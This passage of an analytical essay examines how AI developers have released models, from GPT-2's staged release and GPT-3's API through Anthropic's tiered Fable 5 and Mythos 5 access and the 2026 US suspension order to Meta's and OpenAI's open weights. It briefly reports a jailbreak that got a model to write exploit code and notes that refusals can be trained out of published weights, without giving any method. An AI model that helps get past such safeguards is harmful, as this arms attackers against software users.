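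OpenAI said it released the full model partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and partly because of the credibility scores. On Cornell's ten-point scale, people gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was only 0.19, which made OpenAI "more inclined" to release the full model. This is reasonable, but each release weakened the case for withholding the next. Once a model that scored 6.72 was public, withholding one that scored 6.91 protected people from very little. A staged release can therefore end in full publication without anyone deciding that full publication would have been acceptable at the start.

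Withholding GPT-2 also gave OpenAI only limited control over access to such models. By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer an option, because motivated people could copy the results.

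Critics objected to OpenAI's announcement as well as its decision to withhold the model. The digital rights group EFF accepted that the risks deserved debate and took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, but it criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. That complaint was fairest in February, because by November OpenAI had published a long report with its partners' findings, including those that made release look riskier.

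The procedure had some features of good public decision-making, because OpenAI gave its reasons, asked outsiders for evidence and changed its plans in stages. But OpenAI chose the partners, interpreted their findings and set the dates.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered it in June 2020 only through an API, in a private beta, which meant that customers had to apply. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing it:

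1. Selling the technology would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights. An API would bring them within reach of smaller businesses and organizations.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse. Since it could not predict how people would use the models, it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish something it could not take back.

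The second reason is the democratic one, although OpenAI did not use the word "democratizing" in the post. It is the cloud companies' argument, and it was true that a small firm could not have run GPT-3 itself but could use it through an API. This supports offering an API but not withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have rented the model to those who couldn't run it and also published the weights for the few who could. Small firms would still have had the API, and might have paid less if other companies had started hosting the same model.

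Only the first and third reasons explain why OpenAI withheld the weights. If it had released them, rivals could have hosted GPT-3, and OpenAI would probably have earned much less from the model. OpenAI also could not have stopped a spammer from running a private copy.

OpenAI acted on the third reason by requiring every application built on the API to pass a review before going live. The review covered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer would handle misuse. OpenAI cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalization and *astroturfing* (faking grassroots support), and for applications with too few safeguards. It was most suspicious of applications that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked.

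In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that GPT-2 created an incentive for someone to build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale, and that easy interfaces can enable unskilled people to do harm. Seven months later, OpenAI launched an API for producing text. An API is easier to use than weights, so it gives more people the means to do harm, but the company can shut it off, while released weights can't be recalled. Whether offering an API is safer than releasing weights depends on how well the company monitors its use.

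OpenAI later offered evidence that monitoring how people use its models can stop misuse. In a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency gathering views on open weights, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company.

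That is correct, but OpenAI did not report in the filing how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether the hackers moved to another model after losing access, so the size of the benefit is unknown. OpenAI also expected today's most advanced capabilities to spread widely eventually. On that view, withholding the weights delays misuse, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare.

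### From staged release to iterative deployment

In the same filing, OpenAI described GPT-2, GPT-3 and its later products as parts of one continuous strategy, *iterative deployment*. This means gradually giving people access to more capable AI so that they can benefit from it, society can adjust, and the company can learn about misuse it would never have found in a laboratory.

Altman wrote in April 2026 that being nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights was "a misplaced worry", but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out".

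He is probably right about GPT-2. The weights have been public since November 2019, and people have since had far better tools for writing spam. But the nine-month delay did little harm, and OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 what it knew by November, so the precaution wasn't necessarily a mistake even if the feared harm didn't happen.

With iterative deployment, OpenAI kept the gradual approach it had used for GPT-2 but dropped the idea that it should end in full release. GPT-2 came out in stages that were different sizes of one model, until the public had everything OpenAI had planned to release, whereas the stages of iterative deployment are successive products whose weights the public may never get. OpenAI did publish the weights of some other models, such as the speech recognizer Whisper, but of no large language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss in 2025. If OpenAI had been guided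 only by its experience with GPT-2, where its worry proved misplaced, the natural lesson would have been to publish GPT-3 too.

OpenAI had good reasons not to draw that lesson. GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and a more capable model can be dangerous even if a weaker one was harmless. But that also makes GPT-2 very little help in judging whether to withhold GPT-3's weights, so the decision rested on the three reasons OpenAI gave in 2020, one of which was money.

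### The case for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned what OpenAI was doing into a general theory. He pointed out that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that publishing the file gives them both. A developer can instead keep the information private and let people use the tool only in certain ways.

He defined *structured access* as a controlled interaction with two kinds of limit. *Use controls* govern who may use a system and for what. A developer can impose them by training the model not to do certain things, or by vetting users and blocking those who break the rules. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. Both are necessary. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the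 weights, it cannot stop others from training the refusals out.

On this definition, GPT-2's release was not structured access. OpenAI withheld some information for a while, an approach Shevlane called selective disclosure. He thought it worked badly for software because users either know too little to use the tool or know enough to do anything with it. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes wrote offensive things. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, but people could find substitute code online and use the model without restriction.

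With GPT-3, OpenAI could distinguish more finely between uses. A developer could build a math homework helper by putting a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the model declined to name a presidential candidate because it only answered questions about mathematics. OpenAI could see what developers sent to the model, so it could notice if the homework helper was being used for something else.

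Shevlane expected people to object that giving access to a model without releasing its weights puts power in the hands of AI companies. He replied that publishing a model spreads less power than people assume, because someone who downloads it gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it. He then distinguished between "democratization" as wide use and as collective influence over how developers design and deploy the technology. He thought the second sense was closer to how the word is used in politics, and argued that publishing a model undermines any later attempt to make communal decisions about it. Seger and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between use and governance.

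He also doubted that making a technology widely available helps people with less power. If anyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. This argument is stronger for surveillance tools than for a general language model, which an employee can use about as easily as an employer.

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) took a stricter view of the word "democratize" than Seger and colleagues, arguing that one can democratize an AI company's board but not its tools. Kembery still wanted more people to be able to build models where this was safe, and described the problem as a trade-off between access and security.

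### When the company is the only one deciding

Shevlane argues that offering a model through an interface preserves the possibility of collective control, which publishing the model destroys. That seems right, since a law can bind a single company more easily than it can control a file on a million laptops. But nobody had exercised collective control over GPT-3. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and cut off the offenders itself.

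OpenAI could also set and change the rules without giving users a vote. In 2021, as Shevlane noted, OpenAI's documentation discouraged outside developers from using GPT-3 to build open-ended chatbots, but the company later released its own, ChatGPT. It may well have had good reasons for the change, and the public clearly liked ChatGPT.

A company that keeps its model's weights and makes the decisions alone has democratized use of the model and left open the possibility of democratizing its governance later. The value of that possibility depends on how likely anyone is to pursue it, and the company has commercial reasons to prefer that nobody does. Democratizing governance may also get harder if customers come to depend on the company and it grows richer.

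Shevlane would accept most of this. He wrote that structured access gives a developer power that can be distributed only through a wider system of governance, and he suggested several such systems. Governments could set standards for access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or independent civil society bodies could set them. Many developers could also put their models on a shared platform, whose experts would decide who gets which abilities.

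Another proposal, from a survey by Stanford researchers, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), is a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. The board would bring in a wider range of testers. It would also address a conflict of interest in OpenAI's approach, where outside researchers depend on the developer for access and may worry about losing it if they publish something unflattering.

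These ideas share a weakness, since somebody has to make a company accept them. The arguments for structured access include two safeguards, one against users and one against the company, and by 2022 companies had built only the one against users. In June 2026 a government intervened without any of the mechanisms that Shevlane had proposed.

### One model, several tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had at first judged the model too dangerous for general release. This recalls GPT-2, but Anthropic's approach differed because it could vary what each group of users got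 without publishing anything.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched the next version under two names. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model and only the safeguards differ. This is *tiered access*, in which vetted users get a more capable or less restricted version than the public.

| Version | Who gets it | What is blocked |
|---|---|---|
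| Fable 5 | Anyone | Most requests about biology and chemistry, many about cybersecurity, and suspected attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers |
| Fable 5 for biology (planned) | A small number of life science researchers | As above, without the biology and chemistry limits |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | As above, without the cybersecurity limits |

*Classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation, do the blocking. When one detects a forbidden topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

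Anthropic described the launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to "as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". Tiers did well by that standard, because without them Anthropic would probably have kept the model from the public for longer, and most people now had nearly all of it. But the public got the weakest version in the areas where the model was most powerful. Anthropic chose who got the strongest version, in consultation with the US government, so a small hospital with its own security worries could get it only if someone added it to the list.

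The tiers also required more monitoring. For this class of model, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days, including that of businesses, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data. A company can only withdraw access from misusers if it can see what users are doing, which reduces everyone else's privacy too.

### Nineteen days in June

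On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Commerce Department sent the order under export control powers, which governments use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. A US official confirmed the department's role to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

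Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, Americans included.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the finding minor. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt all new launches by leading developers.

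Anthropic's later tests support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one with open weights, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government probably wouldn't have done so if it had thought the whole model unsafe.

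Anthropic's suggestion that there was little to worry about in general was less well supported. When it launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress in a brief first round of testing towards a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

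The order shows that Shevlane was right about one part of the argument over structured access, that an interface leaves the decision open to someone other than the developer. A public authority could overrule Anthropic in an afternoon because the company still held the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could not have switched the model off.

It is less clear whether this was a *collective* decision. An elected government made it, but the order was aimed at foreign nationals, most of whom can't vote in the United States. The government also sent no detailed reasons, even to Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that relations between the company and the government had ruptured earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance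 and fully autonomous weapons. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether that dispute influenced the order.

Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Afterwards it agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. That is more outside control than GPT-3 was ever under. But the arrangement is voluntary and involves only one company and one government. Customers, especially those abroad, are not part of it.

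### What withdrawable access is worth

For most users the loss in June was modest. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, and the order came so early that few businesses could have built much on Fable 5. If the same order had come a year later, it would have done far more damage. Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies shows how far such an order could reach. The firm told them to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call the model without anyone noticing, and to check whether any were set to switch to the newest version automatically.

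According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, about 100 security specialists, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

Companies, as well as governments, can reduce access. Before the order, Anthropic had already planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge for it separately, because it didn't know whether it had enough computing power to meet demand. When the model came back, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, for one week. "Access for everyone" therefore describes a company's current terms, and users can't count on those terms staying the same.

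The power to withdraw access to a model greatly improves safety as long as the company notices misuse in time and the misuser has no equally good alternative. OpenAI noticed the hackers it cut off in time, but it is unclear whether they had an equally good alternative. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could get the same help from other models as from the June jailbreak, so suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

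Keeping the weights would have mattered far more against a universal jailbreak of Mythos-level hacking abilities, which other public models did not have. Anthropic could then have stopped the attackers within hours, which no one could have done for a model with published weights. The case for keeping the weights is strongest for a model well ahead of anything people can download, and it weakens as downloadable models catch up. For both GPT-2 and Fable 5, what withholding achieved depended on what everyone else already had.

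Withdrawal can also be partial, which may be its most useful form. Anthropic added a classifier that fixed the reported weakness for every user at once without changing what most people could do. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

False alarms particularly hurt defenders, since defending software and attacking it start with the same questions. On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. Some weeks later, The Next Web reports, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code for investigators studying a break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

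## Open weights as democratization, 2022 to 2024

From 2022, Meta and Stability AI used "democratizing" to mean publishing a model's weights, which the cloud companies' rented services had not offered. This mostly matches what Seger and colleagues call the democratization of development.

### OPT-175B, for approved researchers

Meta's first argument for open weights as democratization was partly a criticism of APIs. Its paper *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta wrote that the public could sometimes use such models through paid APIs, but that only a few "highly resourced labs" had full research access. It said this made it harder to understand the models and to fix known problems such as bias.

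Meta published the code and a logbook of day-to-day training, which showed how much computing power and human effort the work had taken. Anyone could download smaller versions, with up to 30 billion parameters. To get the full model, researchers had to apply and accept a noncommercial licence, which Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta (2022) reported that by 26 July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access, and 668 organizations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities, had received it.

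"Democratizing" described this decision fairly well. Meta had complained that too few researchers could examine large models, and it then let several hundred more institutions examine one, though it still decided who counted as a researcher. It also hoped to "increase the diversity of voices" shaping the ethics of the technology, which comes close to the governance sense of the word.

### Stable Diffusion, for anyone with a graphics card

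In August 2022, Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers and then to the public. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the model would run on a consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory and make a picture in a few seconds. It described letting people run the model this way as "democratizing image generation".

Being able to run Stable Diffusion mattered as much as having permission to use it. OpenAI was right in 2020 that GPT-3's weights would have been useless to most people, but many people already owned a machine that could run Stable Diffusion. Of the releases in this period, it gave ordinary people the most direct access to the most advanced technology of its kind.

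Stability AI set the safety terms in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence allowed commercial use, made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and had to accompany every copy. The software also included a classifier, on by default, that removed some images, but users could easily adjust its settings.

Neither measure did much for anyone except the user. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) had already reported concerns that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, from drawing public figures. Stability AI described its classifier as removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". This helps users avoid violent pictures they don't want to see, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to make a sexual picture of a real person, since they can loosen the filter.

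Seger quotes Mostaque as saying that open release "puts power back into the hands of developer communities". It does give those communities power, but most of the people in the faked pictures don't belong to them.

### LLaMA leaks

Meta again limited access to approved researchers for its next model, LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced language models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta argued that smaller models would let people without much computing power study them, "further democratizing access". Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes the researchers' claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing). The licence was again noncommercial, and Meta approved applicants case by case, although it described itself as "publicly releasing"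 the model.

A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as a way to "balance responsibility and openness". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, replied that Meta was "in the worst place of all", because its model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, compared the spread of such models to rolling dice on whether someone would discover a dangerous ability.

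Meserole was a little too harsh, because hobbyists used the model too. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Another programmer, who said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, turned it into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights.

Approving applicants was unlikely to keep the model from spreading, because a single approved person could share the file, however carefully the company vetted everyone else. Meta (2023) later counted more than 100,000 requests for access.

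On 6 June 2023, U.S. senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's release of LLaMA. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, but the senators accepted that outsiders with full access to a model can find its weaknesses, and that restricting AI to a few companies could entrench them. Their main objection was that Meta could not control LLaMA as it could a hosted model, and that LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They also accused Meta of releasing the model without any meaningful risk assessment, and asked whether the company had considered offering an API instead.

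Some of their evidence was weak. They wrote that deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) feature women "96% of the time", but according to the headline of the article they cited, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. They also admitted that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed model.

Their best example was a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused and LLaMA fulfilled. The difference had more to do with training than with open weights, because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. Meta could have published a version that did refuse, although, as Shevlane had pointed out, users could have removed the refusals with further training.

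Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, though VentureBeat reported that he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Meta released another model six weeks later.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, for business

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, free to almost anyone who accepted the licence. Meta wrote that it and Microsoft were not the only ones who believed in "democratizing access to today's AI models". Microsoft, its preferred partner, welcomed the model with the line "Democratizing AI through the power of partnership" (reproduced in Techlomedia, 2023). In 2016 Microsoft had used the phrase for services that customers could only rent, but it now applied it to a model they could download, although it also offered to host Llama 2 on Azure.

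This time Meta included versions trained for conversation and hired outsiders to test them with adversarial prompts. It also published a guide to responsible use and a list of forbidden uses. These steps answered much of the senators' complaint about carelessness. On control, Meta argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and solve problems "as a community". Openness does help developers find problems, but a fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

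Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) called it the first open-source model at the frontier and described much more testing than before. Meta tested whether the model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks more than the internet already did, and whether it helped with phishing and hacking. It had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. Meta also released separate models that developers could use to filter harmful requests and answers.

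The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticized the tests, saying that Meta appeared to have no evaluations for racial or gender bias. It also worried that powerful models might help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Meta's results are reassuring about the model as it stood in July 2024, but less so about what people could make of it later with further training. Meta also let developers "customize the safety of their systems". Like Stability AI, it was handing safety decisions to developers, who are often not the people a model could harm.

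| Release | Who could get the weights | Main licence terms | Main safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (May 2022) | Approved researchers | Noncommercial | Approval of applicants |
| Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | Researchers, then anyone | Commercial use allowed, with responsibility on the user | An adjustable filter |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Approved researchers, until the leak | Noncommercial | Approval of applicants |
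| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Anyone except the largest companies | Commercial use allowed, but no improving other language models with it | Adversarial testing, forbidden uses |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Anyone except the largest companies | Commercial use allowed, including training other models under conditions | Tests for weapons and hacking, separate filters, forbidden uses |

### What Llama's licence held back

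The best-known exception is in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, which required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion". Fortune (2023) noted that this seemed to put Llama 2 out of reach of a few of Meta's competitors, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million.

Meta applied Llama 2's 700 million user limit to the month before the release, so a start-up that passed it later would keep its rights to the model. The limit affected only companies that were already enormous, and most of them could afford to build or buy a model, so it does little to weaken the claim of democratizing AI. But it shows that Meta was thinking about its rivals when it wrote the terms.

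A less famous rule, which affected far more people, barred using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other language model. A university could adapt Llama 2, but it could not train its own model on Llama 2's answers (*distillation*). Anthropic puts a similar condition on customers who pay for access to Claude. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output has to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

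Meta also forbade a long list of uses. Few people would object to the bans on fraud and child exploitation, but the list also covers military uses and the running of critical infrastructure. According to Meta's FAQ, for example, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions, which it decides on case by case.

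These rules are hard to enforce, as Solaiman had warned about licences in general. Meta says in the same FAQ that it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. That gives users more privacy than the monitored access that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but it also means the ban will probably restrain an electricity company and not a spammer.

Finally, Meta did not disclose the training data in detail. In *Llama 3.1 8B*, it described the data as about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) "from publicly available sources". Outsiders can't use that description to check whether the data included their own writing, or to trace a bias to its origin.

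Publishing Llama 3.1's training data would have helped people examine the model much more than rebuild it. The largest version took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, or about three and a half years for a laboratory with 1,000 of the same chips. Still, Meta's priorities had changed since 2022. Researchers who received OPT-175B could read the logbook of its training but could not sell anything they made with it. Llama 3.1's users could build a business on the model, but Meta did not publish the data it was trained on.

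### From "open source" to "open weights"

Stability AI and Meta both called their models open source, a term that already had a precise meaning for software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, requires a licence not to discriminate against people or fields of use. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed Meta's lowering of barriers but said that Llama 2 did not meet either requirement, because of the 700 million clause and the forbidden uses. It argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will be valuable, pointing to the core of the Linux operating system, which ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented it.

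EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J, responded similarly. In a post shown in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, it praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading misinformation about it.

Open source rules for software did not settle what the "source" of an AI model is, because programmers write source code but training produces the weights. The Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. According to InfoQ (2024), the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and detailed information about the data.

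Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2 failed, as did Microsoft's Phi-2, Mixtral from the French company Mistral, and Grok from Elon Musk's X. BLOOM would probably have passed with different legal terms. Stable Diffusion was not among the models listed, but its licence makes ethical use a condition, which would probably have caused the same problem.

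Meta immediately rejected the Open Source Initiative's definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Others thought it too weak. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which in his view is the real source code of a neural network. The Initiative replied that developers of medical AI, for example, often can't legally share patients' records. Under the definition, they must instead describe the data well enough for another hospital to build an equivalent set from its own patients. That seems to me a reasonable compromise for medicine, but Llama's one-line description of its data falls short of both the definition and Schneier's stricter standard.

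The Open Source Initiative was also imprecise when it complained, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, that Meta's newer licences exclude anyone in the European Union. According to Meta's FAQ, the exclusion covers only multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), and people in the EU may still use products that contain them.

The term "open weights" avoids most of this argument because it names only what the company releases. The Open Source Initiative uses it to mark what is missing, because without training code or snapshots saved during training, researchers can't reproduce a model or find out when a bias entered it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that the terms should be kept separate because open-weight models "piggyback" on open source's good reputation. Even Meta, when its FAQ raises the question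 of whether Llama is open source, doesn't say yes, but answers that the models have a "bespoke commercial license". People still use "open source" for such models in everyday language, as Nolan (2026) did for Meta's August 2026 release in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*.

A model can spread the ability to build AI even if its licence does not qualify as open source. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, accepted that Llama 2's licence was not an approved one but still called the release a step towards "democratizing technology", as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*. She was right about development, but the release did not democratize governance, since Meta alone wrote the licence's exceptions.

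### Zuckerberg's two arguments

Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of open release on the same day as Llama 3.1, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that it was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. The last two are separate arguments, and the one about the world goes roughly like this:

1. AI could do more than any other modern technology to raise productivity and speed up science and medicine.
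2. A small number of companies should not hold that much power.
3. Open models give more people access to AI and stop power from concentrating.
4. Open models are also safer than closed ones.
5. Governments should therefore support them.

Premise 3 is only partly true. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, but the largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up 405 gigabytes even at one byte each, more than 40 times what Stable Diffusion needed. Individuals could run the small versions, but the large one was mostly limited to companies and universities. Releasing the weights spread power among organizations, which is worthwhile, but fell short of spreading it to everyone.

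Zuckerberg gave different reasons for premise 4 depending on the harm. For accidents, he pointed to outsiders' ability to inspect the models. For deliberate misuse by individuals, he argued that a model should count as dangerous only if it helps them more than a search engine would, and that large institutions running AI at scale could keep small bad actors in check. He thought closing models would not keep them from hostile states such as China, because spies would steal them.

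The argument about small bad actors is hard to reconcile with premise 3. It works only if large institutions keep much more computing power than everyone else, so the safety of open models depends on power staying fairly concentrated. He could consistently answer that he wanted many large institutions instead of a few, but that describes competition among big organizations, a narrower goal than the word "democratizing" suggests.

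His commercial argument needs none of this:

1. Meta needs the best AI for its products, and a competitor that controlled it could limit what Meta builds. (He wrote that Apple's rules and fees for phone apps had already done so.)
2. Llama will stay good enough only if many others build tools and chips for it, much as Linux overtook the private versions of Unix that companies once maintained.
3. Competition is so close that giving away one model loses Meta little.
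4. Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so it loses no sales.

This is the stronger argument, and Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* similarly described the release as an attempt to shape the industry in Meta's favour. Developers partly share Meta's interest. Zuckerberg wrote that they could avoid being locked in to one supplier, keep their data private, and run the largest Llama at about half the cost of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

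Premises 3 and 4 of the commercial argument describe the market in 2024. If Meta got well ahead of its rivals, it would have much more to lose by giving away a model that nobody else could match. But the argument about power would then be strongest, because a single company would hold the best AI. So readers in 2024 could trust Meta to keep publishing models while doing so suited its business, but had little reason to trust it beyond that.

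Zuckerberg was also less sure about safety than the essay implied. A year later, he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

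## How Meta and OpenAI changed course on open weights

After Zuckerberg became more cautious about open weights in 2025, Meta and OpenAI each moved towards the other's old position. Meta had given away its best models since 2023, but it kept the next one closed. OpenAI, which had not published a large language model's weights since GPT-2, released the weights of two. Both companies said throughout that they wanted AI to reach as many people as possible. Their reversals help show whether that aim drives release decisions or whether companies decide on other grounds and then interpret the aim to fit.

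### Meta's letter of July 2025

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring it to everyone. He wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but expected "novel safety concerns" and therefore wanted Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced.

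A year earlier he had argued that open models were safer than closed ones. He did not explain in the letter what had changed his mind, but he did say that people would get the technology from Meta, through its products and devices such as glasses. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the promise had shifted from democratizing development to democratizing use, while the language about putting power in people's hands stayed the same. Nolan took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

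Meta also had business reasons to reconsider open release. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics panned Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model of April 2025. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer. It also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. Zuckerberg mentioned none of this as a reason for caution about open release, so his letter is about equally consistent with safety and commercial motives.

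### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI was already moving the other way. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, a user asked Altman about publishing weights and research. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the top priority.

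The timing suggests that competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek was a reason. Eleven days earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. In the same Reddit session, Altman praised R1 and said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

At the end of March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, and promised extra safety work because people would modify it. The release slipped from June to July. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He justified the delay by noting that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back after publishing them, the same reason the company had given in 2020 for keeping GPT-3 behind an API.

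OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, six days after Zuckerberg's letter. The larger model runs on a single data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Both use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. It has no equivalent of Meta's 700-million-user clause, which Altman had mocked in the spring.

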